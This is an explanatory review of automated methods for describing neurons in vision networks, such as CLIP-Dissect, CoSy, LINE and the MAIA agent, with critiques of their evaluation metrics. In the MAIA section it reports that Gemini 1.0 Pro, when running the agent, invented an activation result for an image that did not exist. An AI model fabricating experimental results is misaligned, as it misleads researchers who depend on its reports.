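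In the early layers, the remaining labels included fewer than 100 different words, and many neurons shared a label. In the first layer of the transformer trained on labeled images, 19 neurons were labeled "green". The late layers had about twice as many different labels, most of them used only once or twice. Colors were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated later. ResNet-50 showed a similar progression, even though a convolutional network's early neurons can respond only to small patches, while attention lets a transformer combine information from the whole image in its first layer.

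CLIP-Dissect's known errors make this finding more credible. The method tends to replace a simple property with a more complex one, such as stripes with "zebra", which would make early layers look more advanced than they are. However, the similar number of labeled neurons in every layer comes from the threshold. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold set at each layer's own average cannot show that one layer is easier to describe than another.

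Dorszewski and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the transformers, which means training them further on a new task. After training on 200 bird species or on eight types of blood cell, the late layers generally had fewer different labels. In the blood-cell models, color and texture labels became more common and object labels less common. They interpret this as a shift toward relevant concepts and forgetting others. However, they describe only one probing dataset and word list, made up of general images and common English words. A neuron that had learned the shape of a particular cell's nucleus would be unlikely to get a suitable label. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore be learning that the method could not detect.

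### Labeled data and logic in place of CLIP

Another option is to use labeled images again, but with a much larger vocabulary. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) compared CLIP-Dissect with one such method, Concept Induction, in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*. They trained a ResNet50V2 network to recognize ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms and streets, and labeled the 64 neurons of a late layer.

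For each neuron, Concept Induction sorts images into positive examples, which activate the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and negative examples, which activate it to at most 20%. A program links the objects listed for each image to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia, then searches for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones. Each step follows explicit logical rules, so a person can trace how a label arose, which is not possible with CLIP's embeddings.

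To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google for it and downloaded the resulting images. They confirmed the label if at least 80% of these images activated the neuron. They then used other downloaded images to check whether the neuron's activation was significantly higher for its own label than for the others. For neuron 1, Concept Induction chose "cross walk", and 89% of the images found with that term activated the neuron. CLIP-Dissect chose "restaurants", and only 32% did. GPT-4, which was given the lists of objects and asked what distinguished the positive images, chose "street scene", and 92% did.

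Dalal and colleagues report 19 labels that passed both checks for Concept Induction, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4. The ranking depends on how one counts:

- The figures for CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 leave out repeated labels. Counted by neurons, GPT-4 leads with 25, followed by Concept Induction with 19 and CLIP-Dissect with 8.
- Concept Induction's 19 labels include "skyscraper" twice, so it has 18 different ones.
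- The 80% rule measures precision, which favors narrow labels. "Night table" has an advantage over "bedroom" because it promises less.
- Concept Induction and GPT-4 both used the lists of objects, which CLIP-Dissect did not have.

In this comparison, however, CLIP-Dissect produced only 22 different labels for the 64 neurons and used "restaurants" seven times, never successfully. Dalal and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect each method's concepts from the activations of the whole layer. The concepts from CLIP-Dissect and Concept Induction were about equally detectable, with an average accuracy of about 92% for each. CLIP-Dissect's labels therefore described things that the layer as a whole represents, but it often assigned them to the wrong neurons.

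### What the word list and CLIP leave out

CLIP-Dissect can only label a neuron with a word or phrase from its concept set. If the right word is missing, the method chooses the best of the others without directly warning the user. Adding words is easy, but a longer list does not help with a neuron that responds to a combination of things. Oikarinen and Weng tried joining pairs of words, using only each neuron's 100 best single words to save time, and found the results promising but inconsistent. They later developed the Linear Explanations method for neurons whose weaker activations follow a different pattern from their strongest ones.

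A second limit is that the method cannot distinguish two patterns if CLIP's embeddings do not, whatever word list it uses. FALCON and SAND share this limit because they also use CLIP to connect images with words. Oikarinen and Weng expect problems with specialized images, such as astronomical ones, and suggest replacing CLIP with a similar model trained for the field.

A neuron may score low because it follows no simple pattern, because the list lacks the right word, or because CLIP does not recognize the pattern, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes. By the 0.16 cutoff, 22% of the neurons Oikarinen and Weng examined in ResNet-50 had no reliable label, but some of them may still be describable.

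The same ambiguity affects specialized versions of the method. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) adapts it to mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with a concept set for that field. It reports that some clinically important features are underrepresented in the networks it examined. The networks may never have learned these features, or the labeling model may have failed to recognize them.

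## How can generated and edited images test a description?

If a neuron responds to dogs, new pictures of dogs should activate it more than randomly chosen other pictures do. Labeled photographs can supply the new pictures when the description is a common noun, but few datasets have a label for "grass near animals" or "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". A text-to-image model can generate pictures for almost any phrase. Describe-and-Dissect uses such pictures to choose among its own candidate descriptions, and CoSy (short for Concept Synthesis) uses them to score descriptions from any method.

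### CoSy's three steps

To score a label, Kopf and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Stable Diffusion XL generates 50 images from the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the label.
2. The network under study processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, such as the ImageNet validation images. This gives two lists of activations for the neuron.
3. Two scores compare the lists.

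The first score, AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), pairs every generated image with every control image. It is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more strongly. An unrelated label should score about 0.5, and a score of 1 means that every generated image beats every control image. The second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), measures how far apart the lists are:

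MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

Suppose five control images produce activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.58. Three labels with three generated images each might then score like this (the activations are invented):

| Label | Activations on generated images | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
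| "animal" | 1.5, 3.5, 7 | 11 of 15 (0.73) | 1.26 |
| "dog" | 5, 6, 7 | 15 of 15 (1) | 2.53 |
| "spaniel" | 9, 10, 11 | 15 of 15 (1) | 5.06 |

AUC cannot distinguish "dog" from "spaniel", because it reaches its maximum once the lists stop overlapping. MAD can distinguish them, but it would favor "spaniel" even for a neuron that responds to all dogs.

### Checks with known answers

The test depends on the generated images resembling what they are supposed to show. Kopf and colleagues used CLIP to measure the similarity between generated images and real photographs of the same 50 ImageNet classes. The close-up prompt scored highest, at 0.72. Three plainer prompts scored 0.70 or 0.71, and "a painting of" scored 0.64. The wording therefore matters little, except when the prompt asks for a painting. For networks trained on Places365, the team used "photo of" instead, because close-ups suit objects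 better than scenes.

The network must also respond to a generated image roughly as it would to a photograph. In four ImageNet classifiers, generated images activated the output neuron for their class slightly more than real photographs of that class did, but the difference was small compared with how much it varied between classes.

Output neurons also served to test the scores themselves, because their correct labels are known. Correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99 in all four classifiers, and randomly chosen class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The average MAD was 6.5 to 13.1 for correct labels and close to zero for random ones. Regenerating the images with ten different random seeds barely changed the AUC for six classes in ResNet18.

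This test is easy to pass. If a neuron's label is "coffee mug", a random class name will usually be something quite different, such as an animal or a vehicle, but someone labeling a hidden neuron may have to choose between "coffee mug", "cup" and "handle". The labels in this test were also mostly names of concrete things, which text-to-image models generate well.

### The ranking in 2024

Kopf and colleagues then scored three methods, MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, on 50 random neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. INVERT, a 2023 method by some of the same researchers, uses labeled photographs and picks the concept whose photographs the neuron's activation best separates from the rest, as measured by AUC. Kopf and colleagues point out that this gives INVERT an advantage when descriptions are also scored by AUC.

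In ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT had an average AUC of 0.96, CLIP-Dissect 0.95 and MILAN 0.44. INVERT had the highest AUC in four of the six networks and tied with CLIP-Dissect in a fifth. In DINO, the transformer trained without labels, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and INVERT 0.73. MILAN never scored above 0.65, so its labels often did little better than chance.

MILAN's low scores reflect both the vagueness of its labels and the limits of the image generator. It often produced phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" or even "nothing". A person could look for white areas in a set of photographs, but a prompt asking for a close-up of them gives a text-to-image model little information about what to generate.

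The same problem affects labels for the simple patterns typical of early layers. All the methods, now including FALCON, generally scored lower in the early layers of ResNet18. Kopf and colleagues show layer 2 neurons that appear to respond to simple patterns but received labels for more complex things. Those labels are probably wrong, but a correct label for an early neuron, such as one naming a particular kind of edge, might also score poorly because it is hard to illustrate.

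The scores also depend on the word list. Kopf and colleagues added the class names of each network's training dataset to CLIP-Dissect's 20,000 common words. When Zaigrajew and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with the standard list, CLIP-Dissect's average AUC for the same layer of ResNet-50 fell from 0.95 to 0.87. They also used a different sample of neurons, so the class names may not explain the whole difference.

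### LINE turns the test into a search

LINE uses generated images to find a label as well as to test one. It keeps a scoreboard, a list of labels with the average activation that pictures of each one produce. To fill it, the system ranks the 1,000 ImageNet class names by the neuron's response to 50 real photographs of each class. It takes the five best names and five random ones, then scores all ten again on generated images so that later labels are comparable. Ten rounds follow:

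1. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a label of one to three words. The prompt forbids labels that it has proposed before.
2. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images of the label, with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The network processes the images, and the neuron's average activation becomes the label's score.

After the last round, the language model proposes one more label that summarizes the three best, and LINE scores it in the same way. LINE then returns the label with the highest score. Zaigrajew and colleagues chose the plain average over AUC because AUC often reaches its maximum and can no longer rank good labels. LINE follows a fixed order of steps, whereas an agent such as MAIA decides what to try next after each result.

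They give a full record of the search for one neuron in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. The best labels on the initial scoreboard were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The search then went as follows:

| Round | Proposed label | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "parallel bars" (already on the scoreboard) | 0.35 |
| 2 | "flat surface" | 0.11 |
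| 3 | "weightlifting" | **1.46** |
| 4 | "bar" | 0.10 |
| 5 | "weighted axis" | 0.16 |
| 6 | "iron" | 0.23 |
| 7 | "heavy bar" | 0.18 |
| 8 | "dumbbell" (already on the scoreboard) | 0.72 |
| 9 | "barbell" (already on the scoreboard) | 0.62 |
| 10 | "weight bar" | 0.64 |
| Summary | "table-based exercise" | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" is not an ImageNet class, so a method limited to those class names could not have found it. But three rounds of the search repeated labels that had already been scored, and the search found nothing better after the third round. The language model's stated reason for "weightlifting" was that the top labels had weights in common, which is false of a pool table. Pictures of pool tables activated the neuron more than pictures of dumbbells did, so the neuron may well respond to both pool tables and gyms, and the final label covers only gyms. Zaigrajew and colleagues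 acknowledge that LINE tends to follow the highest-scoring direction and neglect others.

Joining the three best labels on each scoreboard with "and" is a partial remedy, and it consistently gave better scores than a single label. For ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, it raised the average correlation between the description and the neuron's activations from 0.057 to 0.097. The single label remained the standard output because combined labels can be complicated or consist of synonyms.

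*DEXTER*, a system presented in 2025, searches for a prompt using gradients instead of a language model's guesses. Every step from the prompt, through Stable Diffusion, to the neuron's activation is differentiable, so the system can calculate how to change the prompt to increase the activation. This requires access to the classifier's internals, whereas LINE needs only its activations. In a comparison on features that may bias a classifier, LINE's pictures activated the neurons more on average than *DEXTER*'s did. Pictures from an older gradient method, DiffExplainer, often produced even higher activations, but they contained visual noise that people could not interpret. A high activation therefore does not guarantee that a picture shows anything a label could name.

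### How much the search adds

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on 100 neurons from a late layer of each of six networks. They used CoSy's scores and a second test without generated images. In the second test, SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rates how well the label fits each real photograph in a dataset, and they correlate these ratings with the neuron's activations. The table shows three of the networks.

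| Network and training data | Score | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AUC | **0.97** | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| | Correlation | **0.081** | 0.033 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | AUC | **0.94** | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| | Correlation | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.016 | **0.057** |
| ResNet18, Places365 | AUC | **0.93** | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
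| | Correlation | 0.051 | 0.029 | 0.020 | **0.064** |

LINE had the highest AUC in all six networks. It also had the highest correlation in four of them, but Describe-and-Dissect did better on correlation in both networks trained on Places365. The correlations are very low for every method and vary so much between neurons that differences in the averages are hard to interpret.

Sharing an image generator with CoSy explains only a small part of LINE's lead on AUC. LINE selects the label whose pictures from Stable Diffusion XL activate the neuron most, and CoSy then scores that label with more pictures from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues replaced LINE's generator with FLUX.1 and left CoSy unchanged, LINE's overall AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84, and its correlation hardly changed.

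The deeper problem is that the search and the test both favor labels whose generated images strongly activate the neuron, whichever model generates the images. A simpler version of LINE, which returns the best label on the initial scoreboard without any rounds, had an overall AUC of 0.90. Its correlation was 0.045, almost the same as the full system's 0.047, and was higher in three of the six networks. The ten rounds therefore mostly improve the score they are designed to improve. Consistent with this, the language model proposed the winning label for only about a quarter of the neurons, and the rest kept an ImageNet class name.

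Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute Describe-and-Dissect's low AUC to its use of cropped images, which they think leads to broad labels such as "various perched creatures". They question whether cropping is a sound strategy. But Describe-and-Dissect leads in correlation on Places365, which counts against their view, because a broad label can fit a neuron's activations over a whole dataset better than a narrow one.

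### Removing the described thing

A generated picture of a steam train will probably also show rails, smoke and sky, so a high activation could be a response to any of them. If editing the train out of a photograph lowers the activation while the rails and sky remain, the neuron was probably responding to the train.

*What is Missing?* (2026) treats such changes as causal interventions on the network's input. It studies neurons that respond to the absence of a concept. Removing the relevant object should raise the activation of these neurons, so a researcher who looked only for drops in activation would miss the connection.

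Zaigrajew and colleagues tested some of LINE's labels for neurons in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 by removing the labeled thing from photographs. They chose neurons strongly associated with their labels and used an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, to edit photographs from the Places365 validation set. Removing a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the corresponding neurons almost to zero. Removing or altering a barometer also reduced a third neuron's activation, but by less.

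Other edits failed. For one neuron, the editor left the object in some photographs. For another, it sometimes changed unrelated parts of the picture, and one of six edits increased the activation. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which may have lowered the activation regardless of the content. A person therefore has to inspect the edits, and the published examples cannot show how often LINE's labels pass the test. A useful control would be to use the same editor to remove a different object from the same photograph. If the activation fell just as much, the editing would be the likely cause.

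A program could do some of the inspection. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check for edits used to test vision-language models:

1. A detector and a segmentation model mark the region that the edit should change. For a removal they mark it in the original image, and for an addition in the edited one.
2. The program aligns the two images, so that small shifts do not count as changes.
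3. It measures whether the remaining changes lie mainly inside the marked region.

This check could reveal that an editor repainted the background, but an edit that leaves the background intact can still remove too much. Erasing a whole zebra, like cropping or masking it, cannot show whether a neuron responds to zebras or to stripes. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to turn the zebra plain gray without changing the rest of the animal.

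### Neurons in a monkey's visual cortex

Generated images can also test descriptions of biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) described neurons in macaque V1, where visual processing in the cortex begins, and V4, a later stage. They tested the generated images on a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network trained to predict the neuron's recorded responses to images. The animals did not see the generated images. They kept only the neurons that the twins predicted reasonably well, 438 in V1 and 205 in V4.

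The twins predicted each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet images. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a multimodal language model, wrote detailed captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses, then summarized what the captions had in common. For neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress, it did the same with the 15 images with the lowest predicted responses. It turned each summary into 15 prompts, which the text-to-image model Imagen 4.0 used to generate images.

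Lad and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled each picture and kept the version with the most extreme predicted response. A neuron passed if its best picture ranked above the 95th percentile of the ImageNet images, or below the 5th for descriptions of what suppresses it. For comparison, they adjusted random photographs in the same way.

| Area | Description of | Passed with generated images | Passed with random photographs |
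|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | what activates the neuron | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4 | what suppresses the neuron | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1 | what activates the neuron | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1 | what suppresses the neuron | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The gap between generated and random photographs is large, and the descriptions of V1 neurons mention edges, orientation and contrast, consistent with decades of recordings. But the test is lenient. It counts only the best picture for each neuron, whereas CoSy uses all 50. About 60,000 of the 1.2 million ImageNet images also lie above the 95th percentile, so a picture can pass while producing a much weaker response than the 15 images behind the description. At the stricter 99th percentile, success rates were still 84.4% in V4 and 80.6% in V1, and random photographs almost never succeeded.

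Rotation causes a further difficulty in V1, where many neurons respond only to edges at a particular angle. Lad and colleagues tried the full range of rotations because the image generator could not reliably produce the right angle. A description that mentioned vertical edges could therefore pass for a neuron that responds to horizontal ones, so the test supports the claim that the neuron responds to edges but not the claim about their angle.

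The test images were also generated, whereas the random images were photographs. A stricter comparison would use images generated from another neuron's description, which would share any general peculiarities of generated images. Lad and colleagues raise a related concern about shared bias. The descriptions are based on images from ImageNet, which they expect to overlap heavily with the training data of Gemini, Imagen and the network inside the V4 twin. Shared bias cannot explain the whole result, since the random photographs passed through the same twins and rarely succeeded, but the descriptions may not hold for other kinds of image. The most direct test would be to record from the animals while they view the generated images.

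### How the generator can mislead

The test can fail because the generated image doesn't show what the label describes. In LINE's search, the images for "weighted axis" did not clearly show one, and for abstract labels like this the instructions about lighting and camera angle often shaped the image more than the label did. A low score could then lead a researcher to reject a correct description. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the same problem with medical and satellite images, which general text-to-image models may not render accurately. LINE saves its generated images, which at least lets a person notice the failure.

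The style of generated images is another source of error, because a label's score depends partly on which generator made them. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 produce more stylized pictures than the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images look more like photographs. For neurons in ResNet-50, the best labels found with Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced significantly lower activations than those found with Stable Diffusion XL. Stable Diffusion XL may make better pictures of the same things, or the neurons may respond to dramatic lighting and strong contrast.

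Generated pictures are also less varied than they should be. Kopf and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.89 among images generated from the close-up prompt, against 0.72 between generated images and real photographs of the same class. Fifty such pictures therefore provide much less evidence than fifty independent tests would. This matters most for broad labels. Starting from "pug" and "ladybug", Kopf and colleagues generated images for increasingly general terms, up to "entity", and found no relation between the breadth of the term and the variety of the images. A label such as "animal" may therefore be tested on only a few typical animals, and it could look correct even if the neuron responds only to those.

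Finally, generated images can contain objects that the prompt doesn't mention. A picture of weightlifting normally includes a person, and often a gym with mirrors and racks, whereas a picture of a barbell may show only the barbell. The rise from 0.62 for "barbell" to 1.46 for "weightlifting" could therefore come from the lifting, the person or the room. CoSy's close-up prompt reduces such extras for objects but not for activities and scenes. For those, a researcher could edit the generated pictures to remove the person, then the equipment, and see which removal lowers the activation.

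## What can an agent find by running its own experiments on a neuron?

Unlike LINE, an agent chooses each experiment based on the result of the previous one. For example, if pictures of weightlifting activate a neuron, the agent can then test an empty gym or a person without weights. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that works this way on neurons in image models.

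MAIA grew out of FIND (Function Interpretation and Description), a benchmark that several of the same researchers published in 2023. MAIA's web page, MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), describes FIND as a collection of artificial systems that imitate parts of trained networks and whose structure the researchers know in advance. An agent probes each system with inputs and describes its behavior, and a program scores the description. The agent in that earlier work could handle only text.

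### Tools and instructions

The core of MAIA is GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V writes short Python programs, an interpreter runs them, and the resulting numbers and pictures go back to GPT-4V. One function gives access to the neuron. It takes a list of images and returns, for each, the neuron's maximum activation and a copy of the image in which everything outside the strongly activating region is darker. The programs can also call these tools:

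- **Strongest images.** This returns the 15 ImageNet validation images that activate the neuron most, with their activations and masks. MAIA often starts here.
- **Image generation.** Stable Diffusion v1.5 generates a picture for each prompt that MAIA writes.
- **Image editing.** MAIA writes a prompt and an instruction, such as replacing a dog with a lion. The tool generates a picture from the prompt, and a second model, InstructPix2Pix, edits it. MAIA gets both versions.
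- **Description and summary.** A fresh copy of GPT-4V describes the highlighted regions of the pictures, or summarizes what they share. It has no access to MAIA's hypotheses, so they cannot influence it.
- **Log.** This stores the results. MAIA cannot use unlogged results in later experiments.

A written task accompanies the tools. For describing a neuron, it sets out a loop:

1. MAIA lists several hypotheses, some general and some specific. A hypothesis may name several unrelated things.
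2. It writes a program that tests them.
3. It examines the activations and pictures, revises the list and writes the next program.
4. Once it has confirmed or rejected every hypothesis, it writes a longer description and a short label, or several labels if the neuron responds to several things.

Two of the instructions push MAIA toward narrow descriptions. It should be very specific, for example "dogs running on the grass" instead of "dog", and it should revise its hypotheses only when new pictures activate the neuron more strongly than earlier ones did. Suppose MAIA's hypothesis is "spaniels" and a picture of a poodle produces a moderate activation. This suggests that the label is too narrow, but under the second instruction MAIA should keep it.

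### The bow-tie neuron

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from MIT CSAIL, where the MAIA team worked, describes how MAIA investigated one neuron. MAIA first retrieved the images that activated the neuron most strongly, which showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It proposed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties, then generated and edited images to test each explanation separately. In one experiment, adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's activation.

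A program for such an experiment might look like this (the prompts are invented, but the functions are MAIA's):

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a portrait of a man in an open white shirt"]
    edits = ["change the open collar to a collar with a bow tie"]
    pictures, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    values, masked = system.neuron(pictures)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
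    tools.log_experiment(values, masked, titles, notes)
```

The images that activated the neuron most strongly could not show on their own which feature it responded to, because faces, chins and ties appeared in them together. The edit changes only the neckwear, so if the face or the chin were enough to activate the neuron fully, the activation should barely change.

One edited portrait is still limited evidence, because the editor may have changed the whole outfit, and a scarf or necklace might have had the same effect. MAIA can address the first problem by testing the same object in other settings, such as a bow tie on a pet and on a child, an example from Rott Shaham and colleagues. The second problem requires a control image in which the program adds something else to the same neck.

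### Neurons with known triggers

Because nobody knows the correct description of a real hidden neuron, Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 synthetic neurons whose triggers they chose themselves. Each combines two existing models. Grounded DINO, which is unrelated to the DINO transformer, finds objects that match a text and gives a confidence score. SAM, a segmentation model, outlines them. For the trigger "stripes", the synthetic neuron returns the image with the stripes highlighted and Grounded DINO's score as the activation. MAIA calls it through the same function as a real neuron.

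There are three kinds of trigger:

- **One concept**, such as "stripes" or "tail".
- **Either of two concepts**, such as trains or instruments. If both are present, the activation is the average of the two scores.
- **One concept in the presence of another**, such as a dog when there is also a leash. The neuron highlights only the dog, and it returns the dog's score only if the image also contains a leash.

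The neuron for dogs with leashes should have a leashed dog in all its strongest images, but the masks cover only the dog, so a system that describes the highlighted regions would probably write "dogs". An agent could catch this mistake with a single generated picture of a dog without a leash, because the activation would be zero. The real neuron that responds to grass near animals poses the same problem, and "grass in the presence of a dog" is one of the 85 triggers.

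Rott Shaham and colleagues took the concepts for the synthetic neurons from MILANNOTATIONS, the descriptions that people wrote for MILAN, and checked by hand that the two models could detect each one. The synthetic neurons therefore have no triggers that the models cannot detect, such as simple edges or shapes that unrelated objects share, like the spokes of a bicycle wheel and the petals of a flower. This makes them easier to name than many real neurons.

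Crowd workers saw the true trigger with two descriptions and chose the one that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of cases and to a human expert's in 53%, and the expert's to MILAN's in 83%. The 53% is a tie, although Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA's labels are slightly preferred to those of experts. The experts described only a quarter of the synthetic neurons, or about 21, and ten workers judged each pair. With some 210 choices, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1 points in the paper. The comparisons also show only which description is better, so the preferred one may still be poor.

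### Predicting which new images activate a neuron

To test descriptions of real neurons, Rott Shaham and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from various layers of each of three networks: a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, DINO, and a CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet-50. Eight interpretability researchers, given the same task and functions as MAIA, wrote their own programs to describe a quarter of these neurons. They typically needed seven rounds per neuron, and up to 39 for difficult ones.

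The test then measured how well each description predicted the neuron's response to new images:

1. GPT-4 received a description and wrote prompts for seven pictures that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. For "intricate masks", the first group included "a Venetian mask" and the second "a red bus". The descriptions from MAIA, MILAN and the expert together produced 42 prompts.
2. Another copy of GPT-4 chose, for each description, the seven of the 42 prompts that fitted it best and the seven that fitted it least.
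3. A text-to-image model generated the pictures, and the researchers averaged the neuron's activations over each group of seven.

Pooling the prompts makes the test harder than checking each description on its own pictures. If the three descriptions of the bow-tie neuron were "faces", "bow ties" and "formal clothes", the pool would probably contain portraits without ties, which would lower the average for "faces". But if all three descriptions missed what activates the neuron, few or none of the 42 pictures would show it, and the test would still rank one description first. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the method mainly compares descriptions with each other.

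The table shows average activations. For MAIA's unrelated pictures in DINO, it lists −0.22, the average of the paper's figures for the individual layers, although the paper gives 0.54.

| Network | Pictures | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | fit the description | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| | unrelated | 1.42 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| | difference | 1.57 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 2.81 |
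| DINO | fit the description | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| | unrelated | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
| | difference | 1.35 | 0.64 | 2.15 | 2.20 |
| CLIP | fit the description | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| | unrelated | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| | difference | 1.05 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 1.40 |

MAIA beat MILAN in all three networks, but it clearly beat CLIP-Dissect only in DINO. In the two convolutional networks, the difference in average activation between fitting and unrelated pictures was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments. These averages give more weight to neurons with large activations. When Rott Shaham and colleagues divided each neuron's activations by its 95th percentile, MAIA moved marginally ahead in both networks. The two methods are therefore about equally good in the convolutional networks, at least on this test.

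MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes mostly from late layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, neurons had an average activation of 7.10 on images that matched MAIA's descriptions and 5.41 on images that matched MILAN's. In the block before it, both averages were 1.28. In DINO, most of the gap comes from layer 9 (6.31 for MAIA against 3.50 for MILAN).

In the first two residual blocks of ResNet-152, hardly any description had predictive value. In the first block, pictures that fit MAIA's descriptions averaged 0.78 and unrelated ones 0.69. The experts' descriptions did worse, with 0.46 for fitting pictures and 0.64 for unrelated ones. Stable Diffusion may draw the relevant patterns poorly, or these neurons may respond to something that neither people nor GPT-4V can easily put into words. In either case, more experiments with the same tools would be unlikely to help much.

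The expert averages cover about 25 neurons per network and the MAIA averages cover 100, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

### Can people use the descriptions?

In a further test, participants read a description of a neuron and saw four sets of four real photographs from ImageNet. They had to pick the set that activated the neuron strongly. The other three sets were random, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Ten people judged each of 25 neurons per network.

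| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA again beat MILAN, but human experts beat MAIA in every network, by 4 to 14 percentage points. So the claim that MAIA often matches human experts holds for the synthetic neurons and for generated images in two of the three networks, but not for this task. A description that is too broad can also pass, because the other three sets are random.

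### How much the experiments add

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested which tools matter by running versions of MAIA with different tools on the neurons that the experts had described. With only the ImageNet images that activated each neuron most strongly, pictures that fitted MAIA's descriptions had an average activation of 3.53 in ResNet-152, 1.48 in DINO and 2.34 in CLIP. With Stable Diffusion v1.5, the averages were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62. Generated images thus raised this average a lot in CLIP but barely changed it in ResNet-152, though the ResNet-152 average for unrelated pictures fell from 1.54 to 1.33.

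Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, a stronger text-to-image model, raised the averages to 4.64 in ResNet-152 and 4.34 in CLIP, but lowered DINO's slightly, to 1.88. Rott Shaham and colleagues infer that the quality of the tools limits MAIA more than its ability to use them does. The results show that the tools matter, but they give little evidence about how much the model using them limits MAIA, because both versions used GPT-4V.

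Trials with other models suggest that MAIA's performance depends heavily on the model that runs it. When LLaVA-NeXT, an openly available model, or Gemini 1.0 Pro replaced GPT-4V, both could use MAIA's functions and write experiments, but they tended to describe the returned pictures instead of revising their hypotheses. They also copied examples from the instructions instead of designing new tests, and sometimes invented results. After an experiment with a picture of a dog on grass, Gemini reported an activation of 14.21 for a cat lying on grass, though no such picture existed. Much of LLaVA-NeXT's code did not run, and the model could take in only one image at a time.

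### Where MAIA goes wrong

Rott Shaham and colleagues list three main kinds of failure in MAIA itself: unreliable images, confirmation bias and conclusions from too few examples.

The image generator sometimes adds or leaves out objects, or attaches a property to the wrong part of a picture. It also has trouble with negative instructions, such as a flagpole without a flag. The editor often fails with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. It may also fail to remove an object, remove the wrong one, or change too much of the picture. MAIA is therefore instructed to request replacements instead of removals, for example a plain shirt in place of a bow tie, but failures still occur.

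A failed edit can make a correct hypothesis look wrong. If the image editor fails to remove a bow tie, the activation stays high and the bow tie seems irrelevant. The separate copy of GPT-4V that describes the pictures can catch some of these errors, but only if MAIA calls it and uses the description.

MAIA shows confirmation bias when a generated picture activates the neuron more than any of the strongest ImageNet images. In one case, a single underwater picture did so, and MAIA stopped and wrote a description specific to that picture without testing other underwater scenes or other blue pictures. The instruction to revise hypotheses only after a higher activation may contribute to this, since MAIA has no reason to revise its description after reaching a new maximum. A simple remedy would be to test the final label on several new pictures that fit it and on pictures that differ from it in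 one respect.

Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision. They also warn that a problem may exist even if a search does not find it.

### Cost and reliability

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, ran MAIA on neurons of their own choosing. They replaced GPT-4V with a GPT-4o version from August 2024, which was cheaper and performed better. The results for 100 random neurons from a late layer of each network were:

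| Network and layer | Cost | Neurons without a description after the first run |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, last block | about $65 | about 10 |
| ViT-B-16 (a vision transformer), MLP in layer 11 | about $116 | about 20 |

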